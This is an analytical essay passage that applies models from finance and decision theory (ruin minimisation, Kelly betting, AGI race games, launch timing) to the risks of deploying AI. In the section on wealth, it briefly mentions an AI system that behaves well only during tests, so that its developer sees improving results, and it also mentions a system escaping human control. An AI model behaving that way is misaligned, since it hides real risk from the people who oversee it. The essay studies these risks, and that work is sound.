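The third change is to judge the investor's wealth only when she dies. This is defensible because someone who falls into debt and later recovers may be no worse off than someone who was never in debt. To keep the problem solvable, Bayraktar and Young add a floor far below zero, at −200 in their example, and count reaching it as ruin too.

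While her wealth is positive, the investor follows the same strategy as before. Once she is in debt, she borrows more than an investor minimising the chance of lifetime ruin at some lower threshold. With a floor of −200, the formulas imply a risky holding of about 560 when her wealth is just below zero, compared with about 21 for the investor minimising lifetime ruin. Temporary debt no longer counts against her, so she takes large risks to get out of it before she dies.

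The strategy works well by her own measure. Starting from 10, she has a 47% chance of going into debt at some point, but only about a 2.5% chance of dying in debt or hitting the floor. The 2.5% figure depends on somebody being willing to lend more than 500, at the riskless rate, to a person who owns nothing. Penalising the size of the debt at death does not solve the problem either, because she still borrows more when in debt than under the lifetime version.

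In *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Exponential Parisian Ruin*, Liang and Young (2020) studied a compromise in which ruin occurs only if wealth stays below zero for longer than a random period. They had in mind homeowners who owed more than their houses were worth, some of whom held on until prices recovered. Again, the investor's strategy is unchanged when her wealth is above zero and riskier when it is below. The less time she expects to have before her debt counts as ruin, the more risk she takes to get out of debt.

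### Forbidding the loan

Changing the objective did not reduce the borrowing, so in *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Ruin under Borrowing Constraints* (2006), Bayraktar and Young found the best strategy for an investor who cannot borrow to invest. In the worked example, she puts all her wealth into the risky asset when it is 14.64 or less. Above that level, she follows the original strategy, which involves no borrowing at those levels of wealth.

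The ban does not change her behaviour above 14.64, which Bayraktar and Young call a kind of myopia. They had expected a change, because an investor who knows that she will be unable to borrow later might take more risk while she still has money.

The ban prevents the most extreme gambles, but it also raises the investor's chance of ruin, which is her measure of safety. For a wealth of 10, solving the equation numerically gives a chance of ruin of about 55% with the ban, compared with 47% without it and 64% if she had no risky asset to invest in. When she is poor, she still puts all her wealth in the risky asset, because the ban limits the size of the gamble but doesn't remove her reason to take it.

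Raising the interest rate on loans is a less reliable way to limit borrowing. If the investor can borrow at 4% instead of 2%, she borrows only when her wealth is below 10.62. Between 10.62 and 14.64, she puts all her wealth in the risky asset without borrowing. When her wealth is close to zero, however, she borrows more than she would at the lower rate. Each borrowed dollar earns her less after interest, so she must borrow more to have the same chance of avoiding ruin. As the borrowing rate approaches the 6% return on the risky asset, the amount she borrows near zero wealth grows without limit.

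This happens because the risky return is higher than the hazard rate of 4%. If the hazard rate were 6% or more, her chance of dying before her money ran out would be high enough that expensive loans would not be worth the risk. Her borrowing would then shrink towards nothing as the rate rose.

The absence of price jumps may also encourage the borrowing. An investor who has borrowed heavily can sell gradually as the price falls, but a sudden crash could ruin her before she could sell. Bayraktar and Young suggest that adding such crashes to the model might reduce the borrowing, as Jun Liu, Francis Longstaff and Jun Pan had found for investors who maximise expected utility.

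### When both investors do the same thing

The investor is bold near ruin because she has to spend a fixed amount however poor she is. If she instead spends a fixed share of her wealth, larger than the riskless return, she can never run out completely, so ruin has to mean falling to some positive threshold. Her best strategy is then to hold a constant share of her wealth in the risky asset, as a CRRA investor does.

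With the returns from the worked example, a ruin minimiser who spends 4% of her wealth a year holds about 27% of it in the risky asset. A CRRA investor with γ of about 3.7 who discounts future utility at 4% a year would choose the same spending and holding. Toda considers values of γ from 2 to 5 typical. As with the developer in the launch example, an observer could not tell from the investor's choices alone which rule she was following.

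In their paper on the correspondence, Bayraktar and Young worked out when this can happen. They compared a person who minimises the chance of ruin, taking her spending as given, with a person who chooses both spending and investments to maximise the expected discounted utility of lifetime spending. When the two spend the same amount at each level of wealth, they can invest alike over a range of wealth only if spending is a straight-line function of wealth there, with a slope equal to the utility maximiser's discount rate ρ, which measures her impatience.

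The utility function must then have hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA). This means that absolute risk aversion has the form

−u″(c)/u′(c) = 1/(a + bc)

for some constants a and b, where c is now the rate of spending. CARA is the case in which b is zero, and CRRA the case in which a is zero and b is 1/γ. The converse also holds, so that an investor with the right HARA function who spends in the same way as the ruin minimiser will also invest in the same way.

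The main step of the proof is short. Let V(w) be the highest expected utility that the second investor can achieve. It satisfies an equation much like the one for ψ:

(ρ + λ)V = (rw − c)V′ + u(c) + max over π of [(μ − r)πV′ + ½σ²π²V″]

Her best risky holding is −((μ − r)/σ²) × V′/V″, the same formula as the ruin minimiser's but with V in place of ψ. If the two holdings are equal, then ψ′/ψ″ = V′/V″, which means that ψ′ = kV′ for some negative constant k. Multiplying the equation for V by k and subtracting the equation for ψ removes every term that involves interest or investment, and leaves

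(ρ + λ)kV − ku(c) = λψ

Now differentiate both sides with respect to wealth. The utility maximiser spends up to the point where an extra dollar of spending is worth as much as an extra dollar of wealth, so u′(c) = V′. Substituting this and ψ′ = kV′, and dividing by kV′, gives (ρ + λ) − c′(w) = λ, or

c′(w) = ρ

Spending therefore rises with wealth at the constant rate ρ. Bayraktar and Young then solve the ruin problem for this spending rule and find that the risky holding is also linear in wealth, which implies the HARA form. The utility function depends on how ρ compares with the riskless return.

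| Slope of spending | Matching utility function | Risky holding as wealth rises |
|---|---|---|
| Above r | Absolute risk aversion falls as spending rises; CRRA if spending is proportional to wealth | Rises |
| Equal to r | CARA | Stays constant |
| Below r | Absolute risk aversion rises with spending, and utility peaks at a finite level of spending | Falls to zero at the safe level |

Economists usually dismiss the utility function in the last row as unrealistic because it implies that people will pay more for insurance as they get richer. Bayraktar and Young point out that this behaviour is reasonable for people who are minimising their chance of ruin and are close to the safe level. The safety-first rule may explain their behaviour more naturally than the utility function does.

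The theorem covers only some safety-first investors. It does not cover the one in the worked example, whose spending is fixed, because an investor with the kind of strictly concave utility function that Bayraktar and Young assume would spend more as she became richer. The argument also fails if the riskless return or the discount rate changes over time. The two rules can therefore lead to identical risk-taking, but only in a special class of cases. Whether anything in AI development corresponds to spending or wealth is a separate question.

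The comparison also takes the ruin minimiser's spending as given, because she would otherwise choose to spend as little as possible. Every dollar she spends raises her chance of ruin, and a pure safety-first rule gives her no reason to spend money on enjoyment.

### Maximising utility under a limit on ruin

One way to give her a reason is to combine the two rules. *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint on the Probability of Lifetime Ruin* (Bayraktar and Young, 2008) has the investor choose her spending and investments to maximise expected utility while keeping her chance of going bankrupt before death at or below a chosen limit. Basak and Shapiro's probability limit applied to a single date, whereas this one covers the investor's whole life.

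To solve the problem, Bayraktar and Young replace the limit with a penalty. The investor maximises

the expected utility of her spending until death or bankruptcy + P × the chance of going bankrupt before death

where P is zero or negative. When P is zero, she treats bankruptcy as having a utility of zero. That may be too lenient, because the utility of spending very little can be negative, in which case she may prefer bankruptcy to years of hardship and run down her wealth on purpose. As P becomes more negative she protects herself better, and her chance of ruin falls. If the utility of spending nothing is finite, a large enough penalty brings that chance to zero.

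The chance of ruin changes smoothly with the penalty P, so she can find the right penalty by bisection. She picks a value, calculates the resulting chance of ruin, and keeps halving the range until she meets the limit. Some penalty always works, provided the limit is no higher than the chance of ruin she would have accepted without it. The problem in Arzac's example, where no penalty could reproduce the limit, therefore does not arise here. For a given starting wealth, the investor who obeys the limit behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who attaches a fixed penalty to bankruptcy.

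The limit applies to the chance of ruin at the moment she makes the plan. Suppose she sets it at 5% and then loses half her money. Her chance of ruin is now higher than 5%, but under the original plan she continues with the same penalty. If she reapplied the 5% limit at her new level of wealth, she would need a harsher penalty and would have to change how she spends and invests. After a run of good luck, a milder penalty would be enough. An investor who reapplies the limit every year therefore follows a different strategy from one who applies it once, even though both accept a 5% chance of ruin at the start.

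## Where wealth, consumption and repeated play fail to describe AI

In Bayraktar and Young's model, an investor who minimises her chance of ruin has to track only her wealth, which she can observe at any moment. Because returns and the hazard rate are fixed, she can decide how much to put at risk from her wealth alone. Her strategy also depends on steady spending, smooth prices, a riskless asset and a market without rivals. An AI developer who wants to follow it has to find an equivalent for each part of the model.

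### Wealth

The natural counterpart of wealth is a margin of safety, meaning how much more could go wrong before a catastrophe became unavoidable. It might include tested safeguards, secure data centres and the ability to switch a system off. Nobody has a common unit for adding these together. The margin can shrink without anyone noticing. An investor who loses a fifth of her money sees the loss in her account, but if an AI system learns to behave well only during tests, its developer may see its test results improve.

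The investor's strategy of being bold near ruin and cautious near the safe level is of little use without a measure of how close one is to either. A developer can cite it to justify a gamble if they think the situation is desperate, or restraint if they think safety is close.

Wealth can also recover after a loss. Parts of the margin resemble savings in this respect, because a company can replace staff or repair a faulty safeguard. But if thieves copy a dangerous model, or a system escapes human control, good management afterwards cannot undo the loss.

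### Spending and death

Spending reduces the investor's wealth even when she takes no risk, and a company's cash burn, the rate at which it uses up its money, works the same way. But the company's ruin is bankruptcy, which is hardly a catastrophe for the public. If the company minimised its chance of bankruptcy, it would gamble more as its cash ran low, perhaps by releasing a product before finishing the safety tests. A safety-first rule about the company's survival could therefore put the public at greater risk.

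Humanity's nearest counterpart to the investor's spending is state risk, the danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition, such as the danger of pandemics or nuclear war. Like spending, state risk makes inaction dangerous, but surviving it leaves humanity no poorer. In the worked example, an investor who starts with 10 and holds only the riskless asset has 5.8 left after five years, and her lowest achievable chance of ruin has risen from 47% to 66%. A world with a constant 0.2% annual risk that survives five years still faces a 0.2% annual risk. Unlike the investor, humanity therefore has no reason to become bolder as time passes, unless something else changes.

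The investor's death has no good counterpart for humanity, because extinction is itself the ruin to be avoided. Her death ends the danger harmlessly, since she can no longer run out of money. If she lived for ever, the same formulas would give her a 64% chance of ruin from a wealth of 10, instead of 47%, and she would put 40 at risk instead of 16.6.

### Prices without jumps

An overnight price fall of 60% would wipe out the investor when she has a wealth of 10 and holds 16.6 in the risky asset. With a wealth of 40 and only 4.1 at risk, she would keep almost 36 even if the asset became worthless. So even in a market with sudden crashes, she could protect herself by keeping her holding small.

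Developers can sometimes do something similar by offering a model to a few customers first, running it on their own computers and withdrawing it if problems appear. Once they publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they can no longer withdraw it, because anyone can copy the weights and the developer cannot recall the copies.

When wealth changes without jumps, it must pass through a mild shortfall to reach a severe one, so the investor can prevent both by preventing the mild one. A developer may have to choose between preventing the most likely accidents and preventing the worst, because an AI catastrophe need not begin with a small accident.

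### The Kelly criterion

Repeated betting provides a separate argument for caution, which needs no disaster threshold. In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p and pays even odds. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of her wealth on heads every time multiplies it by 1 + f when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. Her long-run growth rate per toss is

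p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. If p is 60%, she should stake 20%. The table shows what happens over ten tosses if she starts with 1.

| Stake each time | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 0% |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything produces by far the highest average because a gambler who wins all ten tosses ends with 1,024, but she has only a 0.6% chance of winning them all.

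Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin of this kind. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Eighteen bet their whole balance on a single toss, and 28% of all players went bust. Only 21% reached the maximum payout of $250, although in simulations, betting a constant 10% to 20% of the balance reached it about 95% of the time.

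The case for Kelly's stake rests on a theorem about the long run. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) explains that, with probability one, the ratio of a Kelly gambler's wealth to that of someone who always uses a different, non-optimal bet grows without limit as the number of rounds goes to infinity. The stake also maximises expected logarithmic utility, so a Kelly gambler behaves like a CRRA investor with γ = 1. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* interprets the logarithm without starting from preferences, as giving the growth rate that one gambler experiences over time, whereas expected wealth is an average across many gamblers playing in parallel.

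Paul Samuelson spent decades objecting to the use of this theorem as investment advice. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's method but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. The Kelly stake maximises expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility, and no finite number of rounds guarantees a good result. Ziemba reports 1,000 simulations of an investor who makes 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. In the median simulation, the investor turned 1,000 into more than 17,000, but in the worst one the investor ended with 18.

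Other long-run criteria lead to different choices. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average growth rate by its volatility, and by that measure the best stake on the 60% coin is zero.

The long-run argument does not apply to a single irreversible launch. The theorem requires an endless series of rounds, and *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) adds that it assumes the same bets are available in every round. A launch that might cause extinction may have no next round. The gambler must also be able to divide her stake. Ziemba points out that a Kelly gambler with divisible capital never bets everything unless there is no chance of losing, but nobody can launch a system that puts only 20% of humanity's future at risk.

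Logarithmic utility, like any CRRA function with γ of 1 or more, would still rule out the launch however small the risk. That conclusion comes entirely from treating extinction as infinitely bad, which needs a moral defence that the growth of a gambler's wealth cannot provide. A gambler who stakes everything for ten rounds also makes no mistake in arithmetic if she cares only about expected wealth, because her average of 6.19 already includes the 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

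### A thousand deployments

Developers do make many smaller decisions, and the risks can add up. If N deployments each have an independent chance r of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − r)^N

A probability limit that looks strict for one release can be very weak for a whole programme. If 1,000 deployments each carry an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the risk of each deployment to about 0.001%.

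The total risk depends heavily on whether the deployments would fail for the same reason. Suppose all 1,000 systems are copies of one model, and the only danger is a shared design flaw that has a 0.1% chance of existing and causes a catastrophe if it does. Each deployment still has a 0.1% risk, but the risk for the whole programme is also 0.1%. The table adds two cases in between.

| Risk of each deployment | Total risk over 1,000 deployments |
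|---|---|
| 0.1%, independent | 63% |
| 10% chance that every deployment has an independent 1% risk, otherwise none | 10% |
| Independent, starting at 0.1% and falling by 1% of its value each time | 9.5% |
| One shared flaw with a probability of 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the second row, the average risk of a deployment is also 0.1%. The total risk is much lower than 63% because the developer is unsure whether the whole class of systems is dangerous, in which case a catastrophe is almost certain, or none of them is. Multiplying 1,000 separate safety estimates together would not account for this shared uncertainty.

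Roy's investor spreads her money over several assets so that one failure costs her less. Diversifying AI designs can instead increase the risk of catastrophe. If any single failure would be catastrophic, using 1,000 different designs creates 1,000 chances to fail, whereas copies of one design share the same flaws. A safety-first rule then favours using one design throughout, provided its risk is no higher than that of the others. But if each failure would be survivable by itself, a shared flaw is more dangerous than separate ones, because all the copies could fail together.

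The third row shows why learning matters. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value after every deployment, the total risk never exceeds 9.5%, however many deployments follow. An endless series of risks can therefore leave a good chance of survival if they shrink fast enough. The risk could also grow, since newer systems are usually more capable. If it starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1% of its value each time, the total over 1,000 deployments is 82%.

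### Risk per century

The same formula applies to humanity's long-term survival. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses it to criticise an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposes that Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years, and concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

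Thorstad objects that this reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Humanity would need to keep its risk to about two in a million per century to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving for ten million centuries. Many of the people who worry most about existential risk estimate this century's risk at 15% to 20%. So this seemingly tiny reduction would require the risk in every century to be about 100,000 times lower than their estimate for this one.

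People alive today also have little control over most of those centuries. Thorstad describes existential risk as a coordination problem between generations. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. A developer that limits the total risk of its future deployments has a smaller version of this problem, because its later managers have to respect the limit too.

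In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what this means for the value of preventing a catastrophe. Let each century of human life have a value of v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r

or 4v if r is 20%. Surviving the present century secures its own value of v plus another 4v in expected value afterwards. Halving this century's risk, from 20% to 10%, is therefore worth 10% of 5v, or 0.5v. If the risk were 2% in every century, survival would secure 50v, but halving the risk would save only one percentage point, which is again worth 0.5v. Under these assumptions, no reduction in this century's risk can be worth more than v.

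An expected-utility maximiser who is pessimistic about later centuries may therefore have less reason for caution than the phrase "existential catastrophe" suggests. A safety-first rule without a deadline cannot rank actions if every future century carries the same non-zero risk of extinction, because extinction is then certain eventually, whatever anyone does now.

The investor avoids this problem because she has a safe level of wealth to aim for, and because she will die. Humanity's closest equivalent to a safe level is the future described by what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, in which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Halving this century's risk is then worth 100v, 200 times as much as before. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported,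 but without a later fall in risk, his model gives no astronomical value to preventing a catastrophe this century.

### Rivals who share the ruin

The investor and other people do not affect one another's chance of ruin. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tan takes to mean AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The state that launches first, called the leader, takes nearly all the benefits if the system is safe, but both states suffer the catastrophe if it is unsafe.

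Let V be the value of a safe system, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each state, I the leader's investment, and S the follower's share of the benefits. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. When a state compares leading with following, this cost cancels out, and it prefers to lead if

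V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe does not appear in this condition. Launching has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if V is higher than

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region. Inside it, each state would rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects a loss.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, the leader invests 10, each state loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the follower gains nothing. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects a gain only once V exceeds 62.5. If V is 50, the leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −40. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until V reached 112.5. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 400 enlarges the suicide region, because the leader's break-even value rises to 112.5 while the threshold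 for preferring to lead stays at 12.5.

For the same reason, Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, to do little by itself to slow the race. Both states might conclude that D is higher than they had thought, but D does not affect the choice between leading and following.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the 2026 revision of the paper, he calculates that the leader would wait as long as the planner would if it faced a private liability of 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe. This replaces a formula in the first draft that put the necessary liability at zero if the winner took everything. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post that much collateral, though a smaller sum would still have some effect. Sharing the benefits would also work, and in the example the follower would need a guaranteed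 share of about 44%.

The cancellation depends on a strong assumption. Tan's follower is a state whose rival has already launched, so the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state launches. Suppose a state believes that if it waits, its rival will launch with probability q, and that otherwise nobody will. With S = 0, the expected cost of waiting is q(1 − π)D, and the state prefers to launch only if

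πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

The loss from a catastrophe drops out of this condition only when q is 1. In the example with V at 50, a state should launch if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do so. If the loss from a catastrophe is 400 instead of 200, this threshold rises to 62.5%. The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier, unless each state is certain that the other will launch.

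Throughout the suicide region, a state does best to launch if its rival is sure to launch and to wait if its rival is sure to wait, so both outcomes are stable. This is close to what Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also make a race extremely dangerous, so cooperation is in its interest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the decision before a race begins. Tan reports that they found cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so each side should assume the other is accelerating.

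Whether that is true is a factual question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that this could goad Beijing into one. If so, assuming that q is 1 could help make it so. Reliable monitoring could lower q, and Tan agrees that it would calm the early stages of a race. But he expects it to help less near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system.

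The cancellation also requires the catastrophe to hit both sides equally. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the risk is private, so a player who cuts corners endangers its own winnings. Unsafe development still earns more points in every round. Over the whole race, two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each, while two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair does worse once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. As the title indicates, falling behind made players less safe, much like the investor who gambles more as she gets poorer.

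Tan's model also shows why a state might launch too early, but not how early. The chance that the system is safe rises with the time spent on research, but Tan derives the conditions for launching by comparing payoffs at the moment of launch and leaves the best launch date to future work.

Its most troubling result for a safety-first rule comes from dropping the assumption that both systems are equally safe. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% chance, and that launching first would stop the rival. With D at 200, the ten-point difference in risk is worth 20 to the state, twice the cost of its investment. If the state is sure that its rival will otherwise launch, it should launch first even if its system has no other benefits. Minimising the probability of catastrophe leads to the same decision whenever the state thinks its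 rival is more than two-thirds likely to launch. Two states could each believe that their own system is safer, and the rule would then require both to launch first.

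## When to deploy a dangerous system: what each rule recommends

A decision-maker without a rival can choose freely when to launch a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. Launching carries a transition risk, the one-off danger of moving to a new condition. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce that risk, but it prolongs the world's exposure to state risk, the ongoing danger from pandemics, wars and other technologies, which a safe superintelligence might end. The two rules give these risks different weight, and the best launch date depends on what else the decision-maker values.

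### Maximising the chance of survival

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises an earlier, minimalist model of when to launch superintelligence. In this model, a safe launch permanently ends all danger and an unsafe one causes extinction. The only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives until a safe launch. All safe launches count as equally good, so this is a safety-first rule.

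Let b be the hazard rate of extinction before the launch, and let q(t) be the chance that a system launched at time t is safe. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until t multiplied by the chance of a safe launch:

P(t) = e^(−bt) × q(t)

The slope of P is e^(−bt) × [q′(t) − b × q(t)], which is positive as long as q′/q is greater than b. The decision-maker should therefore wait while the chance of a safe launch, q, is growing at a proportional rate above the state hazard, b, and launch when the two rates are equal.

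Now suppose that research reduces the launch risk r at a constant rate a. Then q = 1 − r and q′ = ar, so the condition becomes ar = b(1 − r), or

r = b/(a + b)

This is the highest launch risk worth taking. The table applies this limit to a system that would have a 50% chance of causing extinction if launched today, assuming the risk falls at 10% a year.

| State hazard per year | Risk at launch | Wait | Chance of extinction during the wait | Total chance of extinction |
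|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 39 years | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 17 years | 15.7% | 23.3% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 4 years | 18.4% | 45.6% |

In the first two rows, most of the remaining danger comes from waiting rather than launching. Slower safety research also raises the acceptable risk, which depends only on the ratio of a to b. If safety improved at 1% a year instead of 10%, a state hazard of 0.1% would justify launching at a risk of 9.1%.

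The answer therefore depends on an estimate of b. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. If these were the only danger, and safety improved at 10% a year, the decision-maker would wait more than a century, until the launch risk had fallen to about one in 87,000. Human-made dangers account for almost all of the tolerance for risk in the table, and they are much harder to estimate.

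If the state hazard never falls, the rule eventually requires launching the system, however dangerous it is, because never launching makes extinction certain and any chance of a safe launch is better. Launching a system with a 1% chance of being safe gives humanity a 1% chance of survival. With a state hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 4,600 years without launching is also about 1%, so no improvement in safety could justify waiting longer than that. If researchers could make no progress, the rule would require launching immediately, with a 99% chance of killing everyone.

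That recommendation is hard to accept. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect another thousand years, but the rule gives them no weight because they end in extinction. If the state hazard were going to fall enough to give humanity a 90% chance of surviving for ever without the system, the rule would reject any launch plan with a total risk above 10%.

The formula also assumes that a safe launch removes all state risk. If the launch only lowers the hazard rate from b to b′, extinction is eventually certain under every plan, so the aim has to be survival until some distant date. In the formula, b − b′ then replaces b. A system that halved a 0.1% hazard would be worth launching at a risk of about 0.5%, and one that left the hazard unchanged would never be worth launching.

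Governments and companies may launch sooner than is best for humanity, even without a race. A government that wants to survive has to count wars and coups that would destroy it but leave most people alive. If it puts its own hazard at 1% a year while humanity's is 0.1%, it will launch after 17 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to 9.1%, instead of waiting 39 years for that risk to reach 1%. Rivals shorten the wait further. Tan points out that standard investment theory predicts delay under extreme uncertainty, but that the fear of losing to a rival can override the reasons to wait.

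Sharing a safety technique could bring the risk down to a level that a government accepts but humanity should not. This does harm only if something else, such as an international agreement, would otherwise have stopped the launch. Suppose the technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 5%, and the government launches at once. With neither the technique nor such an agreement, it would have launched in about three years at a risk of 9.1%, which is worse for everybody.

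### Economic growth and state risk

State risk can change as technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Let δ(A) be the hazard rate at that level and Ȧ the speed at which technology is advancing through it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ever is e^(−X), where

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Faster progress reduces X because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. For example, if the world faces a hazard of 0.2% a year for a century and is safe afterwards, it has an 82% chance of survival. If it gets through the same technologies in 50 years, the chance is 90%. If progress stops halfway, the hazard remains and catastrophe is eventually certain.

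Speeding up can also raise the hazard rate in the short run by bringing dangerous technologies forward. In this model, that does not reduce the chance of long-term survival. Humanity is doomed at any speed unless technology eventually becomes safe, and if it does, it is better to get there sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

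Trammell and Aschenbrenner also offer a reason to expect safety to improve. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. With a CRRA utility function and γ above 1, the hazard rate in their main model first rises and then falls fast enough to leave a chance of permanent survival. This is an economic argument for the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad considered poorly supported. Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of the argument, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new version answers his criticism.

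A modest acceleration has little effect in their numerical example. With a current hazard of 0.1% a year and 2% growth, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

None of this justifies hurrying a dangerous launch. The result applies to state risk when all technologies accelerate together, whereas launching superintelligence early would bring one technology forward before its safety research. In one of the paper's examples, speeding up dangerous technology while safety measures arrive on their original schedule reduces the chance of survival to zero.

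Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risk. If each new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster, running the experiments faster does not change the total risk, while stopping avoids the risk from the remaining experiments. If haste makes each experiment more dangerous, acceleration can increase the total risk. Good policy can offset this, because a society facing more danger at once has more reason to spend on safety, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim that this would always be enough.

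### Trading extinction risk for growth

The survival model gives no credit for prosperity. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies an expected-utility maximiser who values both prosperity and survival. In his simplest model, a planner decides how many years, T, to use an AI system that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries an extinction hazard of δ a year. There is no other extinction risk. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. The planner maximises

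e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

Jones sets utility to zero if humanity is extinct and adds a constant to the CRRA function so that being alive at today's consumption has positive utility. Extinction is therefore a finite loss, whereas zero wealth is an infinite loss for an investor with logarithmic utility.

One more year of AI reduces the chance of survival by a proportion δ and raises utility by a proportion g × c × u′(c)/u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

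u(c)/(u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The ratio rises as people get richer. With 10% growth and a 1% extinction hazard, the planner keeps using the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

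| Utility function | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| CRRA, γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before the gamble stops being worthwhile. With a γ of 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, where today's consumption has a utility of 6, the ceiling is 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. Even unlimited wealth would add little utility, so the planner accepts only a small risk to get it.

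The result is also sensitive to the hazard. If it is 2% a year instead of 1%, the right-hand side of the condition falls to 5, which is below the value of life today, so none of the three planners would use the AI at all. Jones calls both hazard figures "completely made up", so the table can't be used to decide how much risk to take. But it shows that people who agree on the danger can disagree sharply about the decision because they value wealth differently. Poorer people have more reason to gamble because extra consumption matters more to them.

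In Jones's second model, introducing AI carries a one-off risk of extinction, followed by faster growth and perhaps longer lives. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people have a 1% annual chance of dying. The table gives the highest one-off risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
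|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. Utility is already at six-sevenths of its ceiling, and ordinary growth would provide part of the remaining seventh anyway. Longer lives justify much more risk because the ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years. Jones's planner discounts future years at 1% plus the mortality rate. Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable and would by itself justify a 25% risk.

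Caring more about the future can make a planner accept either less or more extinction risk from AI. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as the planner discounts the future less, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in Jones's calculation with a very low discount rate, because the planner is weighing extinction against the early deaths of everyone in an enormous future population.

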